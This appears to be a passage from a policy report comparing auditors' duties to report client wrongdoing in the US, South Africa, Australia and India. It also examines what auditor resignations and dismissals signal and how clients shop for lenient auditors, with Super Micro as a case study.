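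The subject came back within months. Hagy (2026), in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, reported that the board updated its agenda around the start of October, after a public consultation over the summer. By November, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed clients' breaches of law as a current project. The board is considering whether to match auditors' effort to the risk of illegal acts and to align its old standard with Section 10A. Staff are still drawing up a plan, and the board has set no date for a new proposal.

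A stronger standard could make auditors and boards aware of more illegal acts. By itself, it would not lead to many more reports to the SEC, because step 3 would still exclude immaterial acts. If KPMG had looked harder at Wells Fargo, it might have learned how widespread the improper sales practices were, but the SEC would have received a report only if KPMG had also judged the practices material and found the bank's response inadequate.

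## Reporting duties with lower thresholds in other countries

American auditors send the SEC about five reports a year under Section 10A, largely because they must report only after the client has failed to correct something material. South Africa, Australia and India set a lower threshold, requiring auditors to report when they believe or suspect wrongdoing, and none of them requires the auditor to resign. South African and Australian auditors file hundreds or thousands of reports a year. So auditors will report clients in large numbers if the law gives them little discretion, though it is less clear how much warning the reports provide.

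### South Africa

The South African duty dates from April 2006, according to IRBA's *Auditing Profession Act No. 26 of 2005* (2005). Auditors report to IRBA, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors. Under section 45, in acts.co.za's *Auditing Profession Act, 2005* (2005), the duty applies once an auditor is sure, or merely has grounds to think, that there is a past or continuing "reportable irregularity" at the client. This means unlawful conduct by the people who manage the client that is fraud or theft, causes or threatens material financial loss, or materially breaches a fiduciary duty. A large loss to creditors from such conduct is enough even if the accounts are accurate, and the duty applies even if the board is willing to put things right.

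The procedure, partly set out in acts.co.za's *Duty to report on irregularities*, has four steps:

1. The auditor sends IRBA a written report without delay.
2. Within three days, the auditor tells the client's management board and gives it a copy.
3. Within 30 days of the original report, the auditor discusses the matter with the board and sends IRBA a follow-up report. This says whether the irregularity never existed, has stopped or is continuing.
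4. IRBA passes continuing cases to whichever regulator is responsible, such as the tax authority.

An auditor who fails to report commits an offence under section 52, as acts.co.za also shows.

Under Section 10A, the auditor tells the client about a problem before reporting it to the SEC, so an American client can avoid the report by correcting the problem. A South African auditor sends the report first and then tells the client. The client can still avoid a referral to another regulator if it stops the misconduct within the month, so it has a reason to act quickly.

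The follow-up report also shows how many irregularities had stopped, which the American record does not. IRBA (2015) counted 843 reportable irregularities in the nine months to December 2014. By the follow-up report, 408 (48%) had stopped, 432 were continuing, and the auditors had decided that three had never existed. Of the 589 in the year to March 2014, 235 (40%) had stopped by the follow-up report. Some of those that stopped would have ended anyway, and others were probably single events that were over before the auditor noticed them. Still, the figures are at least consistent with the duty giving auditors leverage.

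It is harder to find out what happened to the rest. In 99% of the cases in the later period, IRBA received both reports and closed the file within 40 days. That is good administration, but IRBA oversees auditors rather than their clients, and its counts do not show what other regulators did with the continuing cases. The counts also do not sort the irregularities by subject, so a large theft and an unpaid tax bill may each count as one. The figures are more than a decade old.

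In November 2024, IRBA (2024) published its first dedicated report on reportable irregularities, covering 2022/2023. One of its aims was to embolden auditors, which suggests that IRBA thought they were not reporting everything they should.

### Australia

In Australia, section 311 of the *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII, 2001) requires auditors to write to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a significant breach of the act. They must report a breach that is not significant only if telling the directors or commenting in the audit report will not deal with it adequately. In both cases, they must report as soon as practicable and within 28 days.

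The auditor must also report any attempt to coerce, manipulate or mislead the people doing the audit. A client's lie can therefore trigger the duty even if the auditor never proves what the lie was meant to hide. Section 10A has no equivalent. The duty partly answers the worry that a client will withhold information from an auditor who must report, although the auditor can act only on deception it notices.

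Under ASIC's *Auditor obligations* (2025), one employee's unsupported allegation is usually too little evidence to require a report, but the auditor need not complete an investigation or find evidence that would stand up in court. The auditor must report even if the client has already fixed the problem or ASIC may have read about it in the press. In judging whether a breach is significant, the auditor should consider the penalty for it, any dishonesty, the seniority of the people involved, and the effects on customers and the company's finances. The small sums that KPMG cited in the Wells Fargo case would be only one of these considerations.

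Some Australian thresholds are even lower. The auditor of a superannuation (pension) fund must report every suspected breach of the act, however minor. Auditors of licensed financial firms have seven days to report, and they too must report every suspected breach of some rules, such as those on handling clients' money.

In the year to June 2025, ASIC (2025) assessed 2,456 breach reports from auditors under the main reporting provisions, down from 2,644 the year before. The published table does not break them down by subject. Late or missing accounts may make up a larger share of future reports, because under ASIC's 2025 guide it is significant if any entity fails to lodge its financial report. Earlier guidance applied this only to listed companies and others with special disclosure duties, according to HLB's *ASIC reissues RG 34 expanded auditor reporting obligations explained*.

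ASIC referred 4% of that year's 2,849 breach reports (about 114) for action and closed the rest after assessing them. The total includes 393 reports that did not come from auditors. Even if every referral began with an auditor, ASIC referred only about one auditor's report in twenty. Some of the closed reports may still have been accurate reports of breaches that the client had fixed or that were too small to pursue.

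Australian auditors file thousands of reports a year, but they still don't report everything they should. Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC highlights financial reporting and audit findings for FY 2024-25* (2025) describes ASIC's finding that some auditors had not reported significant breaches, including possible breaches of the rules on their own independence. A low reporting threshold can produce many routine reports while auditors still withhold the awkward ones. An auditor may lose the engagement by reporting that it was never independent of the client, whereas it risks little by reporting that the client filed its accounts late.

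ASIC is unlikely to catch an auditor who stays silent. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, found that ASIC reviewed 183 audits over five years, while companies and other entities lodged 125,653 financial reports. Those reviews led to six investigations and one enforcement outcome. ASIC said it planned to review 25 audit files in 2025–26 and choose some at random. Random selection is an improvement because it can show how often auditors stay silent about clients nobody already suspects, but 25 files will give only a rough estimate.

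### India

India's duty covers only fraud. Section 143(12) of the Companies Act 2013 applies when an auditor has reason to believe that the company's officers or employees are committing or have committed fraud. If the fraud involves at least 10 million rupees, a little over $100,000, the auditor must report it to the central government. The auditor must report a smaller fraud to the board or its audit committee, and the company must disclose it in the board's annual report.

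For a large fraud, the auditor has two days to tell the board or audit committee, which then has 45 days to reply. The auditor then has 15 days to send the government a report with the reply. The government may therefore wait two months for the report, which is long enough for a dishonest manager to move money or destroy records. But unlike an American board, the board cannot stop the report by promising to fix the problem.

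India's government does not appear to publish a yearly count of these reports, a breakdown by subject or a record of what it did with them. The design of India's reporting duty can therefore be compared with the others, but its results cannot.

### Limits on resignation

An auditor can try to avoid reporting by leaving first, and Section 10A does little to prevent this. India and Australia have each tried to make such exits harder.

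In 2023, India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, told auditors that resigning does not release them from the duty to report suspected fraud. The country's securities regulator had already made it slower for auditors to leave listed companies. Since 2019, an auditor who resigns within 45 days of the end of a quarter must first finish the report on that quarter's results. One who resigns later must also finish the next quarter's report, and one who has signed off on the first three quarters must complete the year. An auditor who has found something alarming must therefore report on the accounts before leaving, though the client can still make the remaining work difficult.

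In Australia, the auditor of a public company generally cannot resign without the consent of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Until 2015, ASIC normally let a resignation take effect only at the company's annual meeting. It then agreed to allow resignations at any time if it had no concerns, such as a dispute over the accounts, and if the company's members learned the reasons. ASIC's current guide is *Resignation, removal and replacement of auditors* (2024). According to the Australian National Audit Office's summary of the policy, ASIC will generally refuse consent if the departing auditor reports a disagreement with management or learns that the resignation is connected with opinion shopping.

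ASIC seldom refuses a resignation because of concerns about independence or audit quality. ANAO counted 3,289 applications to resign in the five years to June 2024, of which ASIC refused 149. Only eight refusals, about one for every 400 applications, were for these reasons. Another 132 were administrative, mostly after ASIC began including incomplete and wrongly lodged forms in its figures. ASIC recorded no reason for the other nine.

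Eight refusals could mean that auditors in a dispute know they will not get consent and therefore stay, or that auditors do not mention disputes when they apply. An auditor who wants to leave quietly has an incentive to give a bland explanation, which ASIC cannot easily challenge if it has not seen the audit files.

The Australian rule also has a large gap, because a company's members can vote to remove its auditor without ASIC's consent. ASIC received 1,283 removal applications in the same five years. Refusing a resignation may therefore keep the auditor in place only as long as the client wants it there. The Indian approach seems more promising for early warning, because a duty that continues after resignation does not require an unwilling auditor and client to stay together.

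### Fear of penalties and "crying wolf"

In Takáts's model of "crying wolf", high fines for failing to report lead banks to report too much. The authorities cannot easily tell afterwards how suspicious an unreported transaction looked at the time, so a bank risks a fine even for an honest misjudgement.

A simplified version of the bank's choice shows the problem. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *q* the chance that the authorities discover an unreported crime, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing a report. The bank does better by reporting whenever

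*p* > *c* / (*qF*).

If a report costs a bank $1,000, the fine is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the bank will report anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $100 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. If the best threshold for society is 5%, the bank sends far too many reports in both cases. Takáts suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. With the $10 million fine, a $49,000 fee would raise the threshold to 5%.

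The same formula suggests why auditors can report too little while banks report too much. American banks may not tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction, so they rarely lose the customer by reporting. An auditor's client usually finds out. If a report gives the auditor an even chance of losing $2 million in future fees, *c* is about $1 million. With a $10 million fine and a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is also $1 million, so the auditor saves nothing by reporting even when it is certain of the crime. Professional pride and the risk of suspension also matter, but a penalty that makes banks report too much could still fail to make an auditor report.

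Evidence from banks gives the theory some support. Takáts pointed out that American fines and reports had both risen while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. This fits the model, but prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001. The Italian inspections that Gara and colleagues studied are evidence against the theory, since the extra reports were not all poor ones.

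The South African figures are a weak test of whether frightened auditors report on flimsy grounds. In the last nine months of 2014, IRBA received reports at a rate of about 1,120 a year, nearly twice the 589 it received the year before. The share of irregularities that "did not exist" fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, when it should have risen if auditors had been reporting on flimsy grounds.

This is some evidence that auditors are not raising false alarms, but the auditors themselves decide whether an irregularity existed, and they may be reluctant to admit that they reported one by mistake. A large number of accurate reports about minor matters would also score well on this measure. To make that problem detectable, IRBA would need to publish how serious the irregularities were and how many led another regulator to act.

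The breadth of Australia's reporting duty is a simpler explanation for the volume of reports than fear of enforcement, especially where the auditor has to report every breach. ASIC checks few audits, and ANAO found that 88% of ASIC's enforcement outcomes against auditors over five years were for unpaid levies or missing annual statements.

### Sorting reports and using two triggers

A large number of reports does less harm if the regulator can find the important ones. The table uses the invented example of 10,000 companies, 300 of them with seriously false accounts, in which the regulator can investigate only 100 reports a year. It compares choosing those reports at random with choosing the ones backed by the strongest evidence.

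| Evidence that triggers a report | Reports received | Real cases found, choosing at random | Real cases found, choosing the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 61 | 48 | 48 |
| Strong | 371 | 40 | 70 |
| Moderate | 1,791 | 14 | 70 |

Lowering the reporting threshold leaves the regulator worse off if it cannot tell strong reports from weak ones, as Takáts's model predicts. If it can rank them, lowering the threshold from very strong to strong evidence raises the number of real cases it finds from 48 to 70. Lowering the threshold further finds no more cases, because the regulator has no time for the extra reports. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on reports that state the evidence clearly and a regulator with the expertise to judge it. ASIC asks auditors to describe the circumstances, the extent of the problem and what the client is doing about it, and details like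 these make ranking possible.

A law can also help sort reports by setting two triggers. Auditors in India must report large frauds to the government and smaller ones to the company's board. In Australia, they must report significant breaches to ASIC, and other breaches only if the client will not deal with them. India's rupee threshold is easy to apply but can miss serious misconduct that involves little money. Australia's test catches more, but it leaves the auditor to judge what is significant, and a reluctant auditor can use that discretion to avoid reporting.

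South Africa instead sorts cases by requiring two reports. The auditor sends the first at a low threshold, so IRBA hears of the matter early, without waiting for certainty. A month later, the auditor supplies the information IRBA needs to decide whether to refer the matter. IRBA also learns which clients have stopped the irregularity. This seems the best of the three designs for early warning, provided that someone reads the first reports promptly, because a month is too long to wait when an irregularity is about to cause serious harm.

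### Comparison with the American record

In the year to June 2024, Australian entities lodged 23,616 financial reports, and ASIC assessed 2,644 breach reports from auditors, or about 11 for every 100. If Section 10A covers roughly 10,000 companies, its five reports a year amount to 0.05 for every 100, and the Australian rate is more than 200 times higher. South Africa doesn't publish the number of audited entities alongside its reports, but it would need more than two million for its 2014 pace to be as low as the American rate.

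These populations differ. The Australian reports cover pension funds, investment schemes and licensed financial firms as well as ordinary companies, and some concern audits outside the 23,616. Many American public companies are also larger and have more lawyers and accountants to catch a breach before the auditor does. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large. The difference in what triggers a report probably explains most of it, since an Australian auditor may have to report something as routine as a missed filing deadline.

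The American reports are much more likely to lead to action by the regulator. The SEC had acted against eight of the first 19 companies whose cases it resolved, while ASIC refers at most about one auditor's report in twenty for action, and a referral is a smaller step than an enforcement case. But Australia could still match or exceed the American system in total cases. At American rates of reporting and enforcement, a country with as many audited accounts as Australia would get about five enforcement actions a year from its auditors' reports. Australia would match that if only one report in 500 led to an enforcement action. ASIC does not publish the share that do, so it is unknown whether the extra reports uncover more serious misconduct or mainly add to its staff's workload.

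## What auditor resignations tell outsiders

When an auditor resigns without reporting to a regulator, outsiders have to work out why. Premise 3 of the early-warning argument assumes they can. Researchers can test this assumption in the United States, where companies have had to disclose changes of auditor since 1971, by comparing those disclosures with what happened later.

### The filing on a change of auditor

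A US public company reports the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for important news that cannot wait for the next regular report. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's guide, describes the procedure:

1. The company files within four business days. It must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reelection or was dismissed, and may not use vaguer terms such as "parted ways".
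2. It discloses any disagreement over accounting principles, disclosures or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report. If there was none, it must say so.
3. It discloses certain "reportable events", such as a material weakness in its financial controls.
4. It publishes the departing auditor's letter of agreement or disagreement, or discloses that the auditor refused to write one.

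Hiring a new auditor is a separate event, which the company can announce in the same filing or in a later one.

The SEC tightened the rule in the 1970s. At first, companies had to disclose disagreements from the previous 18 months, according to *Auditor-Client Disagreements, Auditor Resignations, And Audit Fees Charged By Successor Auditors* (Lei, Zhou and Wang, 2020). In 1974 the SEC extended the period to about two years and added the auditor's letter. It also changed the event that requires a filing. Companies had previously filed only when they engaged a new auditor, so a company that had disagreed with its old auditor could delay disclosure by leaving the post vacant. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) quotes the SEC's complaint that this had sometimes kept significant disagreements from investors for a considerable time.

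### How the reasons go missing

The company writes the filing and can influence whether the auditor's departure counts as a resignation or a dismissal. If it expects its auditor to resign, it can dismiss the auditor first and truthfully report a dismissal.

The auditor's letter is a limited check because the auditor comments only on what the company has written. If an auditor grows uneasy about a client and resigns before the two have openly disagreed, the company can report that there were no disagreements, and the auditor can agree. Both may prefer this, because the company avoids alarming its lenders and shareholders and the auditor avoids a fight with a former client that might end in court. Outsiders who read the company's report and the auditor's letter cannot tell this kind of silent resignation from a resignation over fees.

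Even a real dispute with an auditor can go unreported. When the software company Computer Associates dismissed Ernst & Young in 1999, it told investors that there had been no disagreement. A few years later, the SEC and the Justice Department alleged that the company had fired the firm in retaliation for making it disclose details of its top executives' pay. The company's filing may still have complied with the rules, because it had already made the disclosure Ernst & Young wanted and so had no remaining dispute to report. The Council of Institutional Investors (2008), which represents pension funds, cited the case when it asked the SEC to make companies explain every change of auditor in plain English.

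The council's letter also cites figures from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders. Companies gave no reason for 59% of auditor changes in 2004, 72% in 2005 and about three-fourths in 2006, when investors had to guess the reason for more than 1,000 changes. The 2005 figure comes from the Glass Lewis report *Mum's the Word*, which Accounting Today covered in *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*, and the 2006 figure comes from its successor, *Speak No Evil*. Grant Thornton, one of the larger accounting firms, wanted the SEC to require a reason for every change, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007).

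Companies have to explain a change of auditor only if there was a disagreement or another reportable event, so a missing reason is not necessarily suspicious. Many companies change auditors to save money or to find a firm that knows their industry, but they file much the same document as a company with something to hide. *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?* (Calderon et al., 2011) found that companies used boilerplate language and treated the rule as a formality. Several changes followed serious weaknesses in the company's controls or doubts about its survival, and many of the companies were less than forthright even about those.

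### Resignations, dismissals and vacant posts

Even if the reasons given for an auditor change are unreliable, outsiders can still check whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. Research generally finds that resignations are a worse sign than dismissals. Lei and colleagues matched 1,761 auditor changes between 2003 and 2016 that involved a disclosed disagreement with 1,761 from the same period that did not. The auditor was more likely to have resigned when there was a disagreement, especially if it was a Big Four firm, which can more easily afford to lose a client.

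But companies label the vast majority of changes as dismissals, according to the abstract in Marsh's *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*. In a survey of companies that had changed auditors, tabulated in GAO's *Q8. Which of the following reasons explain why you changed auditors?*, roughly 22% said their auditor had resigned or declined to stand again. The estimate for large companies was only 4%, although the sample was small and the true share could have been as high as 16%. Resignations therefore seem to be rarer at large companies, where a warning would matter to the most people.

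Investors can also look at whether the company had a replacement ready. A company that planned the change usually announces the old auditor's departure and the new auditor's appointment together, while one taken by surprise has to announce the replacement days or weeks after the departure. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* reports results from Lynch (2008), who measured how share prices reacted to each kind of filing. The table gives the abnormal return, which is the change in the share price that movements in the wider market don't explain.

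| What the company announced | Abnormal return |
|---|---|
| Departure and replacement together | No significant change |
| Dismissal, no replacement named | −1.06% |
| Auditor declined to stand again, no replacement named | −2.04% |
| Resignation, no replacement named | −2.86% |

Investors evidently learn something when a company has no replacement auditor to announce, and more if the previous auditor resigned. The 2018 paper found a similar pattern in company accounts. Its measure of likely manipulation, a score calculated from a company's financial ratios, was linked to auditor changes mainly when the auditor had resigned and no replacement was announced. The same was true of bankruptcy risk. A high score is a reason to suspect manipulation but doesn't prove it, so this is weaker evidence than a link to restatements or convictions would be.

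When an auditor gives a client plenty of notice as a professional courtesy, its resignation becomes less useful as a warning, even if neither side intends to hide anything. The client has time to find a replacement and can announce both events in one filing, to which investors barely react.

### Dismissals late in the year

Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens examined about 1,400 auditor dismissals to see whether the company's explanation or the date of the dismissal better predicted later trouble. Companies that disclosed disagreements or other concerns raised by the auditor were no more likely to restate their accounts than companies that disclosed none (summarised in Roddel, 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*).

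The date of the dismissal was more useful. Companies nearly always hire their auditor early in the financial year, so a company that dismisses it in the second half has changed its mind within months. Companies that dismissed their auditor in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after the year ended, had a roughly 40% higher chance of a future restatement. They also tended to have more delistings and to report more material weaknesses in financial controls.

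Burks and Stevens attribute this to disputes that the companies did not disclose. Another possible explanation is that an auditor who takes over late rushes and makes mistakes that need correcting later, but their analysis favoured disputes. Late dismissals did not come with more disclosed disagreements, even though disputes should have produced them, which suggests that companies were keeping the disputes quiet.

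By a rough estimate from the PCAOB's figures, about 8% of companies that change auditor announce a serious restatement within a year. If that rate held for early dismissals, a 40% increase would bring the rate for late ones to only about 11%. An investor who sold after every late dismissal would be reacting to a false alarm about eight times out of nine. The timing of a dismissal could be more useful to a regulator deciding which companies to examine first, since an examination that finds nothing does little harm.

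Lei and colleagues found that new auditors charged more when the previous auditor had disagreed with the client, apparently because they saw a disclosed disagreement as a risk. The results on wording do not directly contradict this finding. A company that admits to a dispute may also be one that settles it properly, in which case no restatement follows. Burks and Stevens also studied only dismissals, whereas disagreements are more closely associated with resignations.

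### Auditors who left failing Swedish firms

Restatements are an imperfect measure of wrongdoing because many of them correct honest mistakes. *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?* (Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues, 2026) uses police and court data instead. It covers 6,271 very small Swedish companies that could choose whether to have an audit and that went bankrupt. The researchers checked whether the authorities had suspected or convicted a board member of each company of economic crime.

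When the auditor had left in the two years before a company's bankruptcy, the authorities suspected accounting fraud within two years after the bankruptcy in 38.3% of cases, compared with 22.5% for the other companies. After adjusting for differences such as the company's debts and the board members' criminal records, the risk was still 73–81% higher where the auditor had left. Convictions showed a similar pattern. The link was much less consistent for tax fraud and other economic crimes.

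The result is stronger evidence than a link to restatements, but it doesn't clearly show that the auditors were warning anyone. The study counts a departure as a resignation even when the client ended the engagement. Accounting fraud under Swedish law can also occur without any intention to deceive, since it includes neglecting the books altogether and can include filing accounts late. An auditor might leave because the client has no proper books, and prosecutors might suspect a crime for the same reason. The departure would then predict the suspicion without revealing anything hidden.

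The companies were also unusually suspect, since more than a fifth of those whose auditors had not left came under suspicion. Among healthy companies, where fraud is rarer, a larger share of departures would be false alarms. Even in this sample, more than six in ten departures were not followed by any suspicion of accounting fraud.

The link was stronger after Sweden made audits voluntary for small companies in 2011 than when every company needed one. One possible reason, which Alexeyeva and colleagues had suggested, is that compulsory audits lead to more departures for ordinary reasons, such as unpaid fees, and these obscure the suspicious ones. If so, a law that makes audits compulsory, like the one in Illinois for AI developers, may also make each departure harder to interpret.

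### The British statement of reasons

The American rule lets the client give the first account of why its auditor left, while British law requires the auditor to give it. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, an auditor leaving a listed company must give the company a statement of its reasons. The company must then send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to excuse it from doing so. Auditors leaving other companies must also give reasons, except in some routine cases.

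This removes the client's control over the wording, but the auditor may still prefer to keep it bland. In 1999, Dunn and colleagues studied resignation letters that British auditors wrote under an older law, and found that very few mentioned any problem that shareholders or creditors should know about. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* cites this as a sign that disclosures are uninformative in Britain too. The finding doesn't prove that, since few of the clients may have had serious problems. Settling the question would require comparing statements made under the present law with what later emerged about the same companies.

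A resigning auditor has reasons to keep its statement vague even when it is legally free to be frank. Its other clients will read the statement and may wonder what the firm would write about them. An auditor that accuses a client also has to defend the accusation, possibly without access to the client's records.

### Ernst & Young's resignation from Super Micro

Ernst & Young (EY) was explicit when it resigned in October 2024 during its first audit of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that makes servers for AI. In 2020, Super Micro had paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief.

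In late July 2024, EY told Super Micro's audit committee that it had concerns about governance, transparency and whether it was getting complete information, and that the annual report might be late. The board then appointed a special committee to investigate, according to Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*. In August the short seller Hindenburg Research, which makes money when the shares it bets against fall, accused Super Micro of accounting improprieties. EY resigned in October, before finishing the audit. NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns after raising concerns* reported that EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it and was "unwilling to be associated" with management's financial statements.

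That wording also mattered legally. An auditor's loss of trust in management is one of the few circumstances in which American rules require a company to disclose why its auditor changed. Because EY had put its loss of trust in writing, it was very hard for the company to file an uninformative notice.

Super Micro's shares fell 33% on the day it disclosed the resignation, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. That was more than ten times the average fall Lynch found for a resignation with no replacement named. Investors could hardly have missed the warning, but they received it three months after EY first raised its concerns in private, and after Hindenburg had published its own.

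The company disagreed with EY and hired BDO, another large firm, in November. On December 2 it announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts did not support EY's conclusions. It did not expect to restate its financial results. ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence* reported that the shares rose more than 20% that morning.

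Outsiders had reasons to be cautious about this verdict. The special committee consisted of one director, who had joined the board in August to lead the review, according to Fortune (2024). A law firm and a forensic accounting firm assisted her, but Super Micro did not publish the full findings. The committee also recommended that the company replace its chief financial officer and appoint new legal leadership, which is hard to reconcile with a finding that nothing was wrong. Weber, who directs a fraud and forensic accounting programme at Salisbury University, told CFO Dive that the company had "whitewashed the allegations" and should release the whole investigation.

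Super Micro filed its overdue annual report in February 2025 and blamed EY for the delay. According to Fortune (2025), the review had cost $18.6 million by then. At that point, EY's resignation looked to many investors like an expensive false alarm.

In March 2026, Super Micro reported that US prosecutors had indicted three people associated with the company and that a board member had resigned, according to Boardroom Alpha. The case concerns the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, in breach of US export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe involving its AI servers* that in July a court in Taiwan detained two Super Micro employees in a related investigation. In August, the company announced the results of its own investigation: it had fired several employees, and it maintained that senior management had not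 known of the scheme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and the company says its financial reports are unaffected, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, in *涉嫌違反出口管制 美超微員工已離職！*.

EY objected that what management and the audit committee told it was unreliable. It did not publicly mention export controls, and nothing that has emerged shows that it knew of any smuggling. Nobody has shown that the accounts were false, so the resignation remains unconfirmed as a warning about them. There is more support for reading it as a warning about how the company was run, because the committee that rejected EY's conclusions also wanted the company's top finance and legal officers replaced.

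Fortune (2024) reported that the 2024 review included the company's export control policies. If the prosecutors' allegations are true, either the reviewers missed the most serious problem or it arose after the review. Either way, a company's own review is a poor basis for deciding that an auditor raised a false alarm.

### How far outsiders can rely on a departure

The parts of an auditor's departure that a company controls least are the most informative. A company cannot hide that its auditor has changed, and the change alone points to a higher risk of restatement. It has some control over the timing, but often cannot wait until spring to dismiss an auditor who is about to object to the accounts, so late dismissals provide extra information. It has the most control over the wording, which therefore has almost no predictive value in routine dismissals, although an auditor willing to write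 as EY did can still get investors' attention.

Premise 3 is therefore true only in a weak sense. Outsiders can use auditor departures to decide which companies to examine more closely, but they usually cannot tell from a departure whether something is wrong or what it is. A duty to resign without explaining why would tell them little more, because a client that expected the resignation could dismiss the auditor first. Requiring auditors to give a public reason does not solve the problem either if they respond with stock phrases.

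Burks and Stevens suggest that regulators ask why an auditor left. In 2010 the SEC asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. Blue Wave replied that the auditor had exaggerated its expertise and lacked a work ethic, and that its main contact at the firm was still in school. It said it had kept the auditor longer than it wanted because it did not want to file its annual report late. None of this would normally appear in an Item 4.01 filing. This was only the client's account, but a regulator can ask the auditor the same questions and compare the answers.

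## Hiring a more accommodating auditor

A listed company that loses its auditor has to find another before it can file its next audited accounts. Super Micro hired BDO the month after EY resigned, even though EY had written that it could no longer rely on what management told it. Nothing suggests that BDO was more lenient, but other clients may look for an auditor that is. Premise 4 of the early-warning argument holds only if they can't undo a warning this way.

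Most of the research concerns clients that dismissed their auditor, although a duty to withdraw would produce resignations.

### What counts as opinion shopping

In 1988 the SEC defined opinion shopping as searching for an auditor willing to support an accounting treatment that helps the company meet its reporting goals, even though the treatment "might frustrate reliable reporting". *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) uses this definition. A company that changes auditor to cut its fees, or to get a firm that knows its industry, is not opinion shopping, even if the new auditor happens to give a more favorable opinion. Neither is a company that honestly believes its auditor has made a mistake, though outsiders will find it hard to distinguish this from shopping.

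A company can also shop for a lenient auditor by keeping its current one because it expects any other to be stricter. That may make the audit less reliable, but it doesn't undo a warning, because no auditor has left. Premise 4 is about switching, but researchers often count both kinds of shopping, which makes some of their totals look alarming.

### Lennox's method

Opinion shopping is hard to measure because nobody sees the opinion the dismissed auditor would have given. Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. They found that the new opinions were generally no more favourable, and concluded that shopping did not work.

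Comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they change auditor can hide how the change helped them. Suppose 100 struggling companies all received clean opinions last year and then changed auditor. Their old auditors would have given 80 of them a bad opinion this year, but the new auditors give only 50 of them one. The change saved 30 companies from a bad opinion, yet it seems to have backfired because bad opinions rose from none to 50 between the two years.

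Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, proposed a different test in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000). It has three steps:

1. Take a large sample of companies, including those that kept their auditor. Fit a statistical model that predicts the chance of an unfavourable opinion from last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether it changed auditor. Allow each factor to matter more or less after a change.
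2. Use the model to make two predictions for every company, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it switches. One of the two is always hypothetical.
3. Check whether the gap between the two predictions helps to explain which companies switched, after allowing for other reasons to switch, such as rapid growth or financial trouble.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Last year's opinion | Chance of a bad opinion if the company keeps its auditor | Chance if it switches |
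|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | 40% |
| Clean | 4% | 7% |

If companies ignored opinions when choosing an auditor, about the same share of both groups would switch, say 4%. If 12% of the first group and 3% of the second switch, and their finances don't explain the difference, the companies are probably shopping for a better opinion. The difference doesn't show why any single company switched. One that moves from a 60% risk to a 40% risk may only have wanted a lower fee.

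### Evidence that clients succeed

Lennox found that the gap between the two predictions was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in Britain. He also found that leaving out the companies that kept their auditors, as the earlier studies had, would have hidden the effect.

Disclosure rules evidently did not stop opinion shopping in the United States. Companies there had to disclose changes of auditor to the SEC, which seemed to make shopping harder than in Britain, where companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the method to 828 American dismissals from 1996 to 1998 and estimated that shopping motivated 17% of them. Most of the unfavourable opinions were going-concern opinions, in which the auditor doubts that the company will survive.

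Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, studied a different kind of opinion, which covers a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch accounting errors. Since 2004, auditors of many American companies have had to judge whether these controls work. Investors learn from an adverse opinion that the published accounts could be wrong, which they would struggle to find out any other way.

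The sample covered clients of the Big Four audit firms from 2005 to 2011 and included 322 dismissals. Companies would have received adverse opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep their auditor. The effect was concentrated in cities where rival audit firms had similar market shares and so competed hard for clients. It was also much stronger among the 85 companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year or later, when a client has a fair idea of what its auditor will conclude. Lennox had likewise found that dismissals motivated by opinion shopping came later in the reporting period than other dismissals.

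Newton and colleagues also examined 1,124 annual accounts that later proved wrong but whose auditors had reported no serious weakness in the company's controls. They found signs of opinion shopping in this group too, which may help explain why investors had no warning. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, another study found that shopping for opinions on internal controls is more common when investors are optimistic, which is when they are least likely to look for problems themselves.

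Newton and colleagues found no sign of shopping for going-concern opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American auditing in 2002. But fewer than 1% of the companies in their sample had received such an opinion the year before. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), Choi, Chung and colleagues found plenty of shopping among about 3,560 American companies that were losing money or running short of cash. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, just after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its old level.

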